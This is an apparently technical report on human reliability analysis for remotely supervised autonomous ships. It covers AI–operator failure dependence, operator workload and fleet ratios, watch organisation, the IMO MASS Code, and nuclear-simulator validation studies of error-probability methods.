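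The AI's failure directly causes the operator's error when the display is misleading, such as a chart that omits a vessel the AI has missed. An unprocessed radar or camera picture weakens this connection if the operator looks at it.

When an analyst suspects that operator error and AI failure are dependent but cannot identify the cause, THERP's five levels of dependence can give a rough estimate. However, Swain and Guttmann devised them for pairs of human tasks, not for a person and a program.

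### When the AI improves

Suppose a new version of the AI in the worked example fails a tenth as often. If the operator's average failure rate stayed at 16%, the risk would also fall tenfold, to 0.32. But the developers will probably have fixed many of the failures that the AI could recognise, so a larger share of the remaining failures will be unannounced, and the operator will have had less practice. The invented figures below account for both changes.

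| | AI failures in 10,000 hours | Operator fails | Losses of control in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old AI** | | | |
| Announced | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Unannounced | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Total | 20 | 16% | 3.2 |
| **New AI** | | | |
| Announced | 0.4 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Unannounced | 1.6 | 49% | 0.78 |
| Total | 2 | 40% | 0.8 |

The risk falls fourfold instead of tenfold. Part of the operator's decline comes from the changed mix of AI failures, not from a loss of skill or attention. Four-fifths of the remaining failures are unannounced, so the operator's average failure rate would rise from 16% to 24% even if the operator still failed in 2% of announced and 30% of unannounced cases.

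*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports a similar effect in a driving simulator with no human supervisor. The researchers trained a neural network to drive a car and tested five successive versions on 2,400 trips each. They then repeated the trips with a safety monitor, a separate program that used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake. Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 31% less often per kilometre than the second. With the monitor, it crashed 13% more often than the second, because the monitor prevented 58% of the fifth version's crashes, compared with about 75% of the second's. The monitor had not changed, but a larger share of the remaining hazards were ones it could not handle.

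An analyst who kept using the old 75% would have underestimated the new crash rate by 39%. Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, but don't claim that it is common. Their car still crashed every few kilometres, and the fifth version was safer than the first even with the monitor in use. A human supervisor might adapt to a new version better than a fixed program does, or might become less attentive.

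In the ship example, the tenfold improvement in the AI cannot increase the risk, because even an operator who always failed would allow only 2 losses of control in 10,000 hours. A smaller improvement could increase the risk, for example if the new AI failed half as often as the old one and the operator's average failure rate exceeded 32%.

How much an improvement to the AI reduces risk also depends on which failures the developers fix. Strigini and colleagues show this with a program that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader. In their illustrative figures, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Making the program ten times less likely to miss the easy cancers, which are 90% of the total, lowers this only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%. Readers usually find the easy cancers without help, but when the program misses a difficult one,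 their chance of missing it too rises from 40% to 90%. Developers of a ship's navigation AI would similarly reduce risk most by fixing the failures that operators are least able to catch, even if these are rare.

### The Liu and Che model

In the worked example, the HEPs are fixed inputs. *Collision Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Considering Mental Workload* (Liu and Che, 2026) makes them depend on how much the operator has to do. It models a crewless ship on a collision course with a crossing vessel. The AI normally proposes a manoeuvre, which the operator assesses and then accepts or rejects. If the AI has no proposal, or the operator rejects it, the operator plans a route and steers the ship by remote control.

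Their fault tree has 38 basic events under three main branches: nobody detects the other ship, someone chooses an unsafe manoeuvre, or the ship fails to carry out a safe one. It includes a case the worked example leaves out, in which the AI proposes a safe manoeuvre and the operator wrongly rejects it.

Liu and Che estimate workload by scoring the visual, auditory, mental and physical demands of each action and adding up the scores. Monitoring scores 20.6, assessing a proposal 27.2 and manual control 41.6. Above a threshold of 25, they assume that the operator reacts in one of two ways:

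- The operator attempts everything and makes more errors. The published values imply that each HEP is multiplied by e^(0.2 × (workload − 25)), which is 1.6 for assessing a proposal and 28 for manual control.
- The operator drops a task, usually one of low priority, such as checking the situation with other people.

The first reaction is assigned a probability of 0.8 during assessment and 0.2 during manual control. In manual control, a basic human error probability of 0.01 then rises to 0.063, and the probability that the operator stops consulting others about the situation rises from 0.0001 to 0.72.

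| | Share of encounters | Failure probability without workload | With workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposes a manoeuvre | 93% | 0.0103 | 0.0419 |
| AI has no proposal | 7% | 0.0184 | 0.1543 |
| All encounters | 100% | 0.0106 | 0.0498 |

(The first two rows give an average of 0.0109 without workload, slightly more than the published 0.0106.)

Workload therefore makes failure almost five times as likely. The result, which Liu and Che call a collision probability, is the probability that the crewless ship fails to avoid a vessel already on a collision course. The other vessel could still prevent the collision by turning away.

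The model represents one kind of dependence between AI failure and operator error well. When the AI has no proposal, the operator has to take manual control, which raises the workload and makes several errors more likely. An analyst who used the same human error probabilities whether or not the AI had failed would miss this effect.

The evidence for the size of the effect is weak. Liu and Che took the probabilities of equipment and software failures from earlier studies, including 0.07 for the AI having no proposal. They calculated most of the basic HEPs with CREAM but do not show their ratings. Their HEP for misdiagnosing the situation is 0.01, whereas CREAM's nominal value for a faulty diagnosis is 0.2. They assumed the figures that turn workload into errors, including the probabilities of the two reactions and the factor of 0.2 in the exponent. In a sensitivity test, they varied this factor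 from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, the implied formula would turn a basic HEP of 0.01 into 1.45 during manual control, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

The failure probability also depends heavily on the order in which an overloaded operator drops tasks. It falls from 0.0498 to 0.0287 with the order that Liu and Che found to be safest.

The workload scores are probably too high. Liu and Che add up all the actions in a phase as if the operator did them all at once, but an operator would normally read the data, plan a route, discuss it and then enter it. No task in the assessment or manual phase scores more than 10.4, so if the operator did them one at a time, the workload would never reach 25 and would add nothing to the risk. Real operators overlap some tasks, so the added risk is probably somewhere between zero and Liu and Che's estimate. However, the scores leave out the other five ships that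 the operator is supposed to be watching, which would increase the workload.

The treatment of shared sensors may be too optimistic. Liu and Che give a probability of 0.032 that the ship fails to collect the necessary data, for instance because of a fault in its radar or cameras. The operator depends on the same equipment, yet the probability that nobody detects the other ship is only 0.0007. If one in ten of these data failures hid the other ship from both the AI and the operator, that probability would be at least 0.003. The communication link raises a similar problem. The tree has separate entries for a failed communication system, with a probability of 0.11, and for losing control through an interrupted link, with a probability of 0.00003, although the same fault could cause both.

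Liu and Che's model also barely accounts for an operator having too little to do. Monitoring falls below the workload threshold, so the model's human error probabilities for noticing an alert or spotting a vessel stay the same after four quiet hours.

### What other recent models assume

*A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Voutzoulidis and Tigkas, 2026) builds a collision fault tree for a freight ship in the North Sea that a remote operations centre (ROC) supervises. It develops the tree alongside an STPA, so that a cause affecting both the autonomous navigation system and the ROC appears consistently in both analyses. It then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would cause a collision. If a cut set contains only one event, that event alone could defeat both the AI and the operator, a shared weakness that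 an AND gate between "AI fails" and "operator fails" could hide.

One of the five accident pathways that Voutzoulidis and Tigkas describe is a conflict over authority during a handover. The operator and the AI may each be working properly while each expects the other to steer, so an analyst who only multiplied their failure rates would overlook this conflict. They do not estimate probabilities, because they found no validated reliability data for several of the functions involved. Their tree can show where the operator's and the AI's behavior depend on each other, but not how much that dependence adds to the risk.

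*Enhancing human−machine interaction safety for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) navigation* (Akyuz and Senol) combines SPAR-H with evidential reasoning to assess navigation failures on a coastal voyage. SPAR-H adjusts for dependence on earlier human errors but not on an earlier software failure, which the analyst has to represent through the performance shaping factors (PSFs).

Bayesian networks can represent shared causes directly. Fog, for example, can be a parent of both the AI's failure and the operator's. *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions using an FTA-FBN model* describes how to convert a fault tree into such a network, using fuzzy sets to compensate for missing failure data. But an analyst can still lose this dependence by treating the network's results as independent when combining them. In *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, Gezer, Kaya and colleagues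 (2026) use a network in which collision and grounding have common causes, but acknowledge that their formula for merging the two into one risk score treats them as independent. For two events with shared causes, this usually overstates the chance that at least one happens, which is the cautious direction for a route planner. The same assumption would understate the chance that the AI and the operator both fail.

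The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) has developed a risk assessment tool for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) that does not need probability estimates. EMSA gives analysts guidance on whether safeguards are independent and on the choice between active and passive human supervision. This avoids false precision, but an analyst who finds that the operator and the AI rely on the same camera still has to judge how much protection the operator adds.

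## How many ships can one operator watch, and how should watches be organised?

Companies want one operator to watch several ships because a ROC with one operator per ship saves little. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four people can cover at 40 hours each, even before leave and training. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) similarly argues that with one remote operator per self-driving car, the only saving over a driver inside the car is lower wages. Each extra ship spreads the cost of the seat but gives the operator another situation to follow and another source of calls for help.

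### Who works in a remote operations centre

The arrangement closest to a ship's bridge is one captain steering one ship. In a job notice, Seafar, a Belgian company that runs inland vessels from Antwerp, describes certified captains who steer vessels of 38 to 110 metres from a desk, in eight-hour shifts with flexible starting times. According to Business in Antwerp's *Semi-autonomous inland shipping*, the centre that Seafar opened in 2022 had six control stations and two traffic-control positions, could handle 20 vessels and was operating 12. Six stations could serve 20 vessels with each captain steering only one at a time, because a captain can steer one vessel after another and a moored barge needs nobody at the controls.

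In *Beyond Technology Scaling remote operations*, Kia (2026), a project manager at Seafar, reports that the company has since equipped more than 55 vessels and passed 25,000 operating hours. Kia lists moving from one vessel to several among the changes its captains face, but gives no count of errors or interventions, so an analyst cannot estimate a human error probability from those hours.

Some centres add a person who watches the whole fleet. MarineLink reports that a centre in Duisburg, Germany, has workstations for three skippers and one traffic controller, who monitors the vessels' movements in the background and is available to the skippers. An early European design for ocean-going ships had more roles. Each operator monitored six ships and could call on captains and engineers, and a supervisor oversaw them all.

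Engineers have begun supervising several ships at once sooner than navigators have. The Norwegian company Massterly runs a ROC for the container ship Yara Birkeland and two electric cargo vessels, Marit and Therese. Kongsberg Maritime obtained approval in principle from the classification society DNV for one chief engineer to control the power, ballast and deck machinery of all three from a workstation ashore. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports approval for one vessel in July 2025, an extension to two vessels per operator in October, and the start of a trial with three in February 2026. By that summer all three were sailing without a chief engineer aboard, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. The partners hope to move the navigator ashore next, and then the captain. DNV's *The future of remotely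 operated machinery* describes a similar plan for ferries, with one chief engineer on duty around the clock in a centre designed for three vessels, though only one ferry took part in the pilot phase.

Moving one role ashore at a time is a cautious way to start, but an engineer's success with three ships is weak evidence that a navigator could manage three. An overheating motor often leaves more time to respond than a crossing ship does, although the Viking Sky's short-lived oil alarms show that machinery can fail abruptly too. The engineer in the three-ship trial also had help from bridge teams still on the vessels. Kenneth Vestly, the technician on the first shift, said that the dialogue with them made the work possible. That help will disappear when the navigators and captains come ashore.

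Companies say more about the move towards having each navigator watch several vessels than about how many vessels that would be. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, sees survey companies moving from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several, and warns against overloading them with data. Haagensen describes one onshore centre overseeing several vessels, which does not mean that one person watches several. MarineLink reports that the OMS centre in Singapore is meant to coordinate several survey vessels at once. Its pilots are certified as masters of ships of 500 gross tons or more, but this does not establish how many vessels one pilot can watch.

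### How long each ship goes unwatched

In their 2025 review of interfaces, Zhang and colleagues describe a "six-ships concept" for open waters with little traffic, in which one operator watches up to six ships and spends about ten minutes of every hour on each. They doubt that this is realistic, because current interfaces barely support monitoring one uncrewed vessel.

Even with a better interface, the rota's six ten-minute visits would fill the hour, leaving no time for calls, breaks or a ship that needs a longer look. Each ship would also go unwatched for 50 minutes at a stretch. Suppose the AI overlooks a boat two nautical miles ahead, eight and a half minutes before a collision. The chance that any part of the operator's ten-minute visit falls within those eight and a half minutes is (10 + 8.5) ÷ 60, or 31%. In the other 69% of cases, the operator does not look at the ship at all during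 that time. The HEP for an unannounced failure of this kind therefore cannot be below 0.69, however alert the operator is.

Shorter visits would help. At one minute per ship, the operator would return every six minutes and always see the ship at least once, though a minute may be too short to notice a mismatch between the chart and the radar. The concept also looks better far out at sea, where a large ship may be visible on radar for most of an hour before it comes close, although a small unlit boat will not be.

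### When two ships need help at once

Calls for help set a different limit. Suppose each ship needs the operator once every two hours on average, for ten minutes, and that the ships call independently of each other. During any ten-minute episode, each of the other ships then makes an average of 10 ÷ 120, or 0.083, calls. The chance that at least one of them calls is:

Chance of a second call = 1 − e^(−0.083 × number of other ships)

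| Ships | Share of time spent on calls | Calls in eight hours | Chance of a second call during an episode | Episodes with a second call in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 17% | 8 | 8% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 25% | 12 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 50% | 24 | 34% | 8.2 |

Going from three ships to six doubles the calls but more than quadruples the episodes in which a second ship calls while the operator is still dealing with the first. A manager who looks only at average workload could easily miss this and conclude that an operator with three ships, who is free for three-quarters of the shift, has room for more.

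A second call does harm only if the operator reaches it too late. Suppose every call comes eight and a half minutes before the danger, and the operator needs three minutes to understand the situation and two to manoeuvre. The operator then spends another five minutes checking the result and handing back to the AI, so each episode lasts ten minutes. A second ship can therefore wait three and a half minutes. If its call arrives at a random moment in the first episode, it has a 65% chance of waiting longer than that. With three ships, about one episode in ten would therefore leave a second ship without a timely response, unless the operator breaks off from the first ship or somebody else steps in. If the HEP for a late takeover was 0.03 with one ship, overlaps would cause more late takeovers than the operator's own slowness.

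Experiments with road vehicles give some support for handling calls in parallel. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators dealt with one or more automated vehicles at road works and could handle several simultaneous requests, within limits. Satisfaction was higher with two requests than with one. But these operators were alert and rested, and the paper suggests that the limit depends mostly on how long a vehicle can go without attention. A car at road works can usually stop and wait, but a ship keeps moving for some distance after its engines stop, and then drifts.

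Operators can also share their ships. SINTEF explains that in the Norwegian system, another remote crew takes responsibility for some of the ships if several have trouble at the same time. If two operators share six ships, an episode on one ship leaves another without an operator only if two more ships call within the ten minutes. The chance of that is about 7%, compared with 15% if each operator had three ships and could not help the other. The real gain is smaller, because the second operator starts without knowing the ship. If the second operator needs three minutes longer to catch up than the one who has been watching, most of the spare time in the example above is gone.

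The result depends more on how often ships request takeovers than on how many ships there are. In an earlier example, a ship requested 40 takeovers a year. Six such ships would make 240 requests a year, and if each takeover lasted ten minutes, only about one a year would coincide with a second request. At that rate, overlapping requests would be a minor reason to limit the number of ships, and boredom and unannounced failures would be the main ones.

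### Why ships call together

These figures all assume that ships call independently, but ships in the same sea area do not. Suppose fog covers three ships for 10% of the time, and 40% of their calls come during it. Each ship still averages one call every two hours, but in fog it calls every half hour, and three ships would fill the operator's time. The chance of a second call during an episode is 49% in fog and 11% in clear weather. Averaged over all calls, it is 26%, compared with 15% if the ships called independently. With six ships, it is 47% compared with 34%. Pooling operators gives less protection when calls cluster like this, because a colleague whose ships are in the same fog will be busy too. A ROC could instead give each operator ships in different waters, but the operator would then have to keep several weather and traffic pictures in mind.

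Data links can fail for one ship or for all of them. Kongsberg Maritime reports that the survey vessel Reach Remote 1 lost its connection at times because seagulls nested on its antennas, and another operator could have helped with that. A network fault in the ROC would cut off the whole fleet. Every ship might then enter its fallback state, and all of them would need attention at once when the link returned. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* describes an extreme case on land, where an emergency produces 147,000 requests for assistance and the United States has only 19,072 remote drivers to answer them. The paper uses queueing theory to size a normal pool, dividing the rate at which calls arrive by the rate at which one operator can answer them. For the six ships in the example above, three calls an hour divided by the six an operator can answer gives half an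 operator's time, but this calculation isn't useful when all six ships call in the same minute.

In that case, the fleet depends on a fallback that keeps each ship safe until somebody is free. Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, a study for the Dutch waterways authority, conclude that inland vessels do not yet have a reliable one. Until they do, Schipper and Hijdra recommend that a competent operator stay in the wheelhouse in case the link fails completely. That removes much of the saving from having one person ashore watch several vessels.

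### Watch length, night work and too little to do

Nobody has published error rates for remote ship operators over a full watch, so the evidence on fatigue comes from ships' bridges and other shift work. In a 2004 review of collisions and groundings, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that a third of the groundings involved a fatigued officer alone on the bridge at night. In Project Horizon, a European study that ended in 2012, 90 officers stood simulated watches. Those who worked six hours on and six off slept less and were sleepier on duty than those who worked four on and eight off.

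A ROC avoids the worst of this, because an operator on an eight-hour shift can sleep at home, in one stretch, in a bed that does not move. But the operator still works at night. Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift work, safety and productivity*, pooled studies from industry and found about 30% more accidents and injuries on night shifts than on morning shifts. The risk was about 27% higher on twelve-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones, and 36% higher on a fourth consecutive night than on the first. These figures cover mostly physical work, so they may understate the effect on someone sitting still and watching a screen. Bell and Williams' factor of 2.4 between the best and worst hours of the day is larger, partly because it compares single hours rather than whole shifts.

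Limits on working hours do little to sustain attention, which can fade within the first half hour of a watch. The international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (STCW) requires at least ten hours of rest in any 24, which an eight-hour shift easily satisfies. British air traffic controllers normally work no more than two hours before a half-hour break. That rule would suit a ROC better than an unbroken four-hour or eight-hour watch, but a centre with one operator on duty would have nobody to cover the breaks.

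Operators can also avoid night work if regional centres in different time zones take turns during their own daytime. Reach Subsea, the owner of Reach Remote 1, plans to control underwater vehicles with this "follow-the-sun" model. For ship supervision, it would avoid the fatigue of night work but require handovers between continents.

Giving an operator fewer ships does not always make the remaining ones safer. One ship on an empty ocean may give its operator nothing to do for days, and a second or third could keep the operator more alert. The extra ships help only if they are busy enough to hold the operator's attention but rarely need it at the same time. A ROC could get some of the same benefit by giving the operator work that also improves safety, such as comparing the AI's chart with the raw radar on a different ship every ten minutes. The operator would then check for unannounced failures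 on a schedule instead of finding them by luck. Airport security keeps X-ray screeners alert by inserting false images of weapons, but a false boat on a navigation display would be riskier, since the operator might turn a real ship to avoid it.

### Handover between watches

Schipper and Hijdra identify 11 main risks in remote navigation, two of which concern handing over control from one person to another: an inadequate briefing, and a failed changeover between the wheelhouse and the ROC. They recommend formal communication procedures, and training for planned and emergency changeovers. Their analysis assumes that operators are rested and have no competing tasks, so it does not cover a tired operator handing over three ships at the end of a night watch.

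The briefing takes longer with several ships. The master mariners surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues said they needed about six minutes to reach the bridge and understand a routine situation. If a remote operator needed as long for each ship, the briefing would take about 18 minutes for three ships and 36 for six, and the first ship's situation would have changed by the end.

Under STCW, if a conventional ship is in the middle of a manoeuvre when the watch is due to change, the relieving officer waits until it is finished before taking over. In a ROC with many ships, the relief may have to wait a long time for a moment when no ship is busy. If each ship has one ten-minute episode every two hours, at least one ship is in an episode 23% of the time with three ships and 41% of the time with six. The outgoing operator could instead hand over the ships one at a time, keeping the busy one until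 it is clear. Two people would then be in charge of different ships at the same desk for a few minutes, so the displays would have to show who has which.

Shorter watches mean more handovers. A ship has three a day with eight-hour watches, six with four-hour watches and twelve with two-hour watches. A ROC could have two operators both follow the ships and take turns in charge, which would give them the benefit of frequent breaks without a full briefing each time.

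### What a second watchkeeper adds

Suppose each of two watchkeepers has a 5% chance of missing a failure. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.25% of cases. Under moderate dependence in THERP, the second person's chance of missing it rises to 18.6% once the first has missed it, so both miss it in about 0.9% of cases. Under high dependence, both miss it in 2.6% of cases. Adding a second person divides the chance of a missed failure by about five under moderate dependence, compared with twenty if the errors are independent.

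Both operators are tired at 03:00. If the failure probability of 0.05 applies at the best time of day, Bell and Williams' factor of 2.4 raises it to 0.12 for each operator, and under moderate dependence both fail in 2.9% of cases. A pair at night is then still slightly safer than one person by day, who fails in 5% of cases.

The dependence between the two watchkeepers varies with how they divide the work. It should be weaker if one follows the AI's chart and the other follows the raw radar and cameras, which would fit Yang and Park's results for separate areas of a display. The Duisburg traffic controller's separate role may help for the same reason. Each watchkeeper may also relax because the other is there, which would raise the 0.05 itself.

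A manager with two operators and six ships can either give each operator three ships or have both watch all six. Suppose an operator watching three ships misses 5% of failures. Under moderate dependence between the operators, joint watching is better if each misses no more than 17% of failures when watching six ships. Under high dependence, the limit is 9%. The simulator studies found that three vessels are harder to watch than one, but they do not show whether miss rates with six ships would stay within these limits.

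### What the MASS Code requires and what it leaves open

The MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Instead, it requires documents that the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, must approve. Each ship needs a minimum safe manning document, which lists the people required to operate it safely and whether each role is on board or in the ROC. The ROC needs such a document for every ship it operates. If it operates several, it also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, which every flag state that issued one of the manning documents must approve.

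The master plan sets the number of ships per operator. If a ROC runs three ships and each ship's manning document calls for one navigator on watch, the documents alone do not settle whether the ROC needs three navigators or one can cover all three ships. If the ships fly two different flags, both flag states have to accept the answer, so the stricter state in effect sets the ratio. IMO wants manning decisions to account for degraded operation, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal running, so a company cannot justify its ratio by average workload alone. The company may also have to revisit the approval when it adds a ship.

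IMO's rules for masters are more definite. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible for a ship at any time. The master may work in the ROC unless there are people on board, when the master should be on board too. A company that leaves even two technicians on each ship would therefore need a master on each ship, wherever its other officers worked.

The Code does not settle whether one master may be responsible for several ships. An IMO working group supported the idea in principle but left the conditions for later, and nobody then discussed them in detail, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft by Germany with three other states and organisations of shipmasters and seafarers. The draft proposes keeping existing manning principles for now and taking up the question in the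 experience-building phase. It also contains a line about not overburdening remote operators with too many systems and interfaces. The manning chapter that IMO adopted has no such line, although IMO had already decided to cover interface design in a different chapter.

IMO asks for enough qualified operators to cover every watch, sufficient rest, and duties "designed to maintain operational attentiveness". Before an operator takes over a watch or a master takes command, they should have enough time to build situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the ROC. IMO does not specify how much time is enough, how long a watch may last, or whether anyone may stand one alone at night. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those STCW requires at sea. But a flag state may accept time in a ROC in place of sea service when operators renew their certificates, so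 an operator could stay qualified for years without handling a ship from its bridge.

The alert provisions come closest to addressing simultaneous calls. A workstation that shows alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation, which helps only if someone is staffing it. Abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship should count as alarms, which require immediate action, so a link fault across the fleet should not appear as a list of minor warnings. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. For a ROC with one operator and three ships, this implies having a second qualified person who can take over the other two ships. IMO leaves it to the flag state to decide how readily available that person must be.

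## How far can the error probabilities be trusted?

A decision to have one operator supervise three ships depends on human error probabilities (HEPs) that nobody has checked against the performance of remote operators at work. The most thorough tests of HRA come from nuclear power, where researchers asked analysts to predict how control-room crews would perform in a simulator, then compared the predictions with the results.

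### The international study

The larger of two such tests took place at a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes how 14 crews of licensed operators handled two kinds of simulated accident, each in a basic and a complicated version. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions, using methods that included HEART, CREAM, SPAR-H and several variants of THERP. The researchers who scored the crews had not seen the predictions, and those who reviewed the predictions finished before seeing the scores.

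*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) lists how many crews failed at each task. Faulty indicators had a large effect:

| Task | Indicators | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate a leaking steam generator | Working | 1 of 14 |
| | Radiation readings missing | 7 of 14 |
| Shut off a valve that has stuck partly open | Valve shown as open | 0 of 7 |
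| | Valve shown as closed | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Working | 0 of 10 |
| | Two of three water levels wrong | 7 of 10 |

NRC's summary gives no failures for the first task. A crew failed if it missed a limit the researchers had set, which was often stricter than in a real risk assessment. Some crews that failed completed the task soon afterwards. The valve is the cleanest comparison because the two groups differed only in what the indicator showed. If the indicator had made no difference, all seven failures would have fallen in the misled group by chance about once in 3,400 times.

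For the leak accidents, the analysts' estimates for each task differed by a factor of about 30 to 100, even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest. For the cooling accidents, the factor was about ten. No method gave consistently high or low estimates, so an analyst cannot ensure a cautious estimate by picking a "conservative" method.

Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One team, using a shortened form of THERP, gave an HEP of 0.025 for the valve with the misleading indicator. All seven crews failed that task, which would have had a chance of about six in a trillion if the estimate had been correct. The team had assumed that crews would have nothing left to diagnose once they were in the right procedure. No estimate can be too high for a task that every crew fails, so some underestimation was inevitable. But for the two hardest leak tasks, a notable number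 of estimates were below even the lower end of the range the results allowed.

The predictions were better at ranking the tasks by difficulty. Taken together, they put the four hardest leak tasks in the correct order but barely separated the five easier ones. Individual teams' predictions were less reliable. The CREAM team, for example, used the same three types of failure for every task and got similar error probabilities for most of them. The correct order is also partly a matter of judgement, because the researchers based it on how much trouble the crews seemed to have as well as on how many failed.

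Most analysis teams made a different mistake about how one failure affects the next. They used THERP's dependence formulas, which can only make a second failure more likely after a first. In the simulator, the seven crews that started emergency cooling too late to meet the first deadline all met the second, 25 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. The delay had brought new cues that helped them. A remote operator who misses a boat at two miles might also see it more clearly on camera at one mile, but with much less time to turn.

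### Different analysts, same method

Nearly every team at Halden used a different method, so a difference between two results could have come from the methods or the people applying them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) separated these effects by having at least two teams apply each of four methods. The nine teams could also visit the plant and interview its trainers.

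Only four crews took part in the US HRA Empirical Study. All four failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that most methods ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, apart from some confusion between the hardest two. For most tasks, teams using the same method estimated error probabilities within a factor of about ten of each other.

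The nine estimates differed most for the easiest task, a standard leak that crews often practise, where they spanned about three orders of magnitude. One SPAR-H team rated the diagnosis as obvious (×0.1) and the time as more than enough (×0.1), while the other rated complexity as high (×5) and time as nominal (×1). Those two ratings alone made their diagnosis multipliers differ by a factor of 500. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts have no shared idea of what the human error probability should be when conditions are good.

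Small differences in assumed timing also mattered. For the hardest task, one method gave a human error probability of 0.01 or 1 depending on whether the analyst assumed seven minutes or nine. An analyst estimating how long a remote operator needs to understand a traffic situation could easily be wrong by two minutes.

NRC describes teams that reached similar total human error probabilities but disagreed on how much came from diagnosis and how much from carrying out the action. This matters to a designer, because a better display might reduce diagnosis errors without reducing slips at the controls.

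More work did not guarantee more accurate estimates. Two teams used ATHEANA, a method in which analysts describe in detail how a crew could fail and then judge how likely each failure is. One team spent 250 hours and the other 90, but both underestimated the HEPs for the two hardest tasks. One of the SPAR-H teams studied the procedures more closely than the other, but its HEPs hardly distinguished hard tasks from easy ones. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes such differences between analysts to a lack of clear guidance in the methods.

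### What transfers to ships

The finding about misleading indicators probably transfers best to remote supervision. A chart that omits a boat puts a remote operator in much the same position as a crew whose panel shows an open valve as closed. The failure rate of seven in seven does not transfer, because it depended on that valve and a five-minute limit. But an analyst who assigns a low HEP to an unannounced failure because the raw radar was available may repeat the mistake of the team that assigned 0.025.

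Analysts are likely to disagree at least as much about ships as they did about nuclear plants. The nuclear teams had written procedures, detailed descriptions of each accident and experienced operators to analyse, whereas an analyst assessing a ROC that hasn't been built has to guess much of this. The nuclear teams also got feedback, which maritime analysts have had very little of. After seeing that it had predicted the leak accidents poorly, the ATHEANA team at Halden adjusted its assumptions about the crews and then predicted the cooling accidents closely. Feedback doesn't always help, though, as other teams did worse the second time.

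Neither study tested how people respond to a failure after a long wait. The accidents began within a short simulator session, and whole crews responded to them. The results therefore do not show how well HRA predicts the vigilance of one person after hours of uneventful monitoring at night.

### What an uncertainty range leaves out

Analysts often give a range with a human error probability (HEP), but the range usually covers only uncertainty about the number itself. De Abreu and colleagues call this parameter uncertainty. They distinguish it from model uncertainty, which arises when several models are defensible, and completeness uncertainty, which comes from whatever the analysis omits. Four of the five methods they reviewed give guidance on parameter uncertainty, but none does much to address the other two kinds.

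In the earlier example of a hurried takeover, SPAR-H's estimate was above HEART's whole range, and neither analysis included the chance of sending an order to the wrong ship. Better data on HEART's task types would narrow its range, but would not show whether HEART was the right model or whether the analysis had left out an important error.

Expert ratings can produce precise-looking results without any data. Suppose five experts put an HEP at 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The average is 0.102, with a standard error of 0.007, but the standard error only measures how closely the experts agree. If they all learned about remote operation from the same few papers, and the true HEP is 0.4, the calculation will not show that they are wrong. Asking a hundred more such experts would shrink the standard error without making the estimate more accurate. The third decimal place in a published operator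 reliability of 0.888 comes from this kind of arithmetic.

Researchers often test a human reliability model by changing its inputs slightly. This can expose a faulty formula or a result that depends on one doubtful rating, but it cannot validate the model, which could pass just as easily if every human error probability were five times too low.

Agreement with a second method does not validate an error probability either. Boring, Forester and colleagues point out that the international study differed from earlier benchmarks mainly in comparing methods with data instead of with each other. On the hardest tasks, several methods agreed reasonably well, but all of them gave error probabilities that were too low. Comparing the methods only with each other would not have revealed this.

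### Is "human error" the right thing to count?

Erik Hollnagel, who devised CREAM, later became a prominent critic of "human error" as a unit of analysis. He and others, including the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, argue that people usually call an action an error only after they know how it turned out. Operators constantly adjust to conditions that no procedure fully describes, and those adjustments explain why things normally go well and why they sometimes go badly. On this view, an analyst who treats the operator as a part with a failure rate studies a small and misleading sample of what the operator does.

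Suppose a remote operator tends to wait half a minute after a takeover request to see whether the traffic clears. In 100 waits, 90 avoid an unnecessary manoeuvre, six make no difference and four make the takeover late. An analyst who counts only late takeovers gets a human error probability of 0.04 and may recommend a rule against waiting. For every 100 waits, the rule would prevent four late takeovers and cause 90 extra manoeuvres, each with some risk.

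The nuclear studies give this argument some support. Under the procedure for the complicated cooling accident, crews had to act when the water level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators. Two of the level indicators had stuck above 12%, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never have acted. In the US study, one crew did not check a wrongly positioned valve but used its own knowledge of the plant to restore the water supply by another route. An analyst who treated every departure from the procedure as an error would have misjudged both cases.

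The objection applies more to long lists of small errors, where the analyst decides what counts as a deviation, than to an outcome such as hitting another ship, which is a failure whether or not anyone judges it in hindsight. An analyst can also record successful recoveries and helpful delays alongside failures, though most HRA methods offer few ways to do so.

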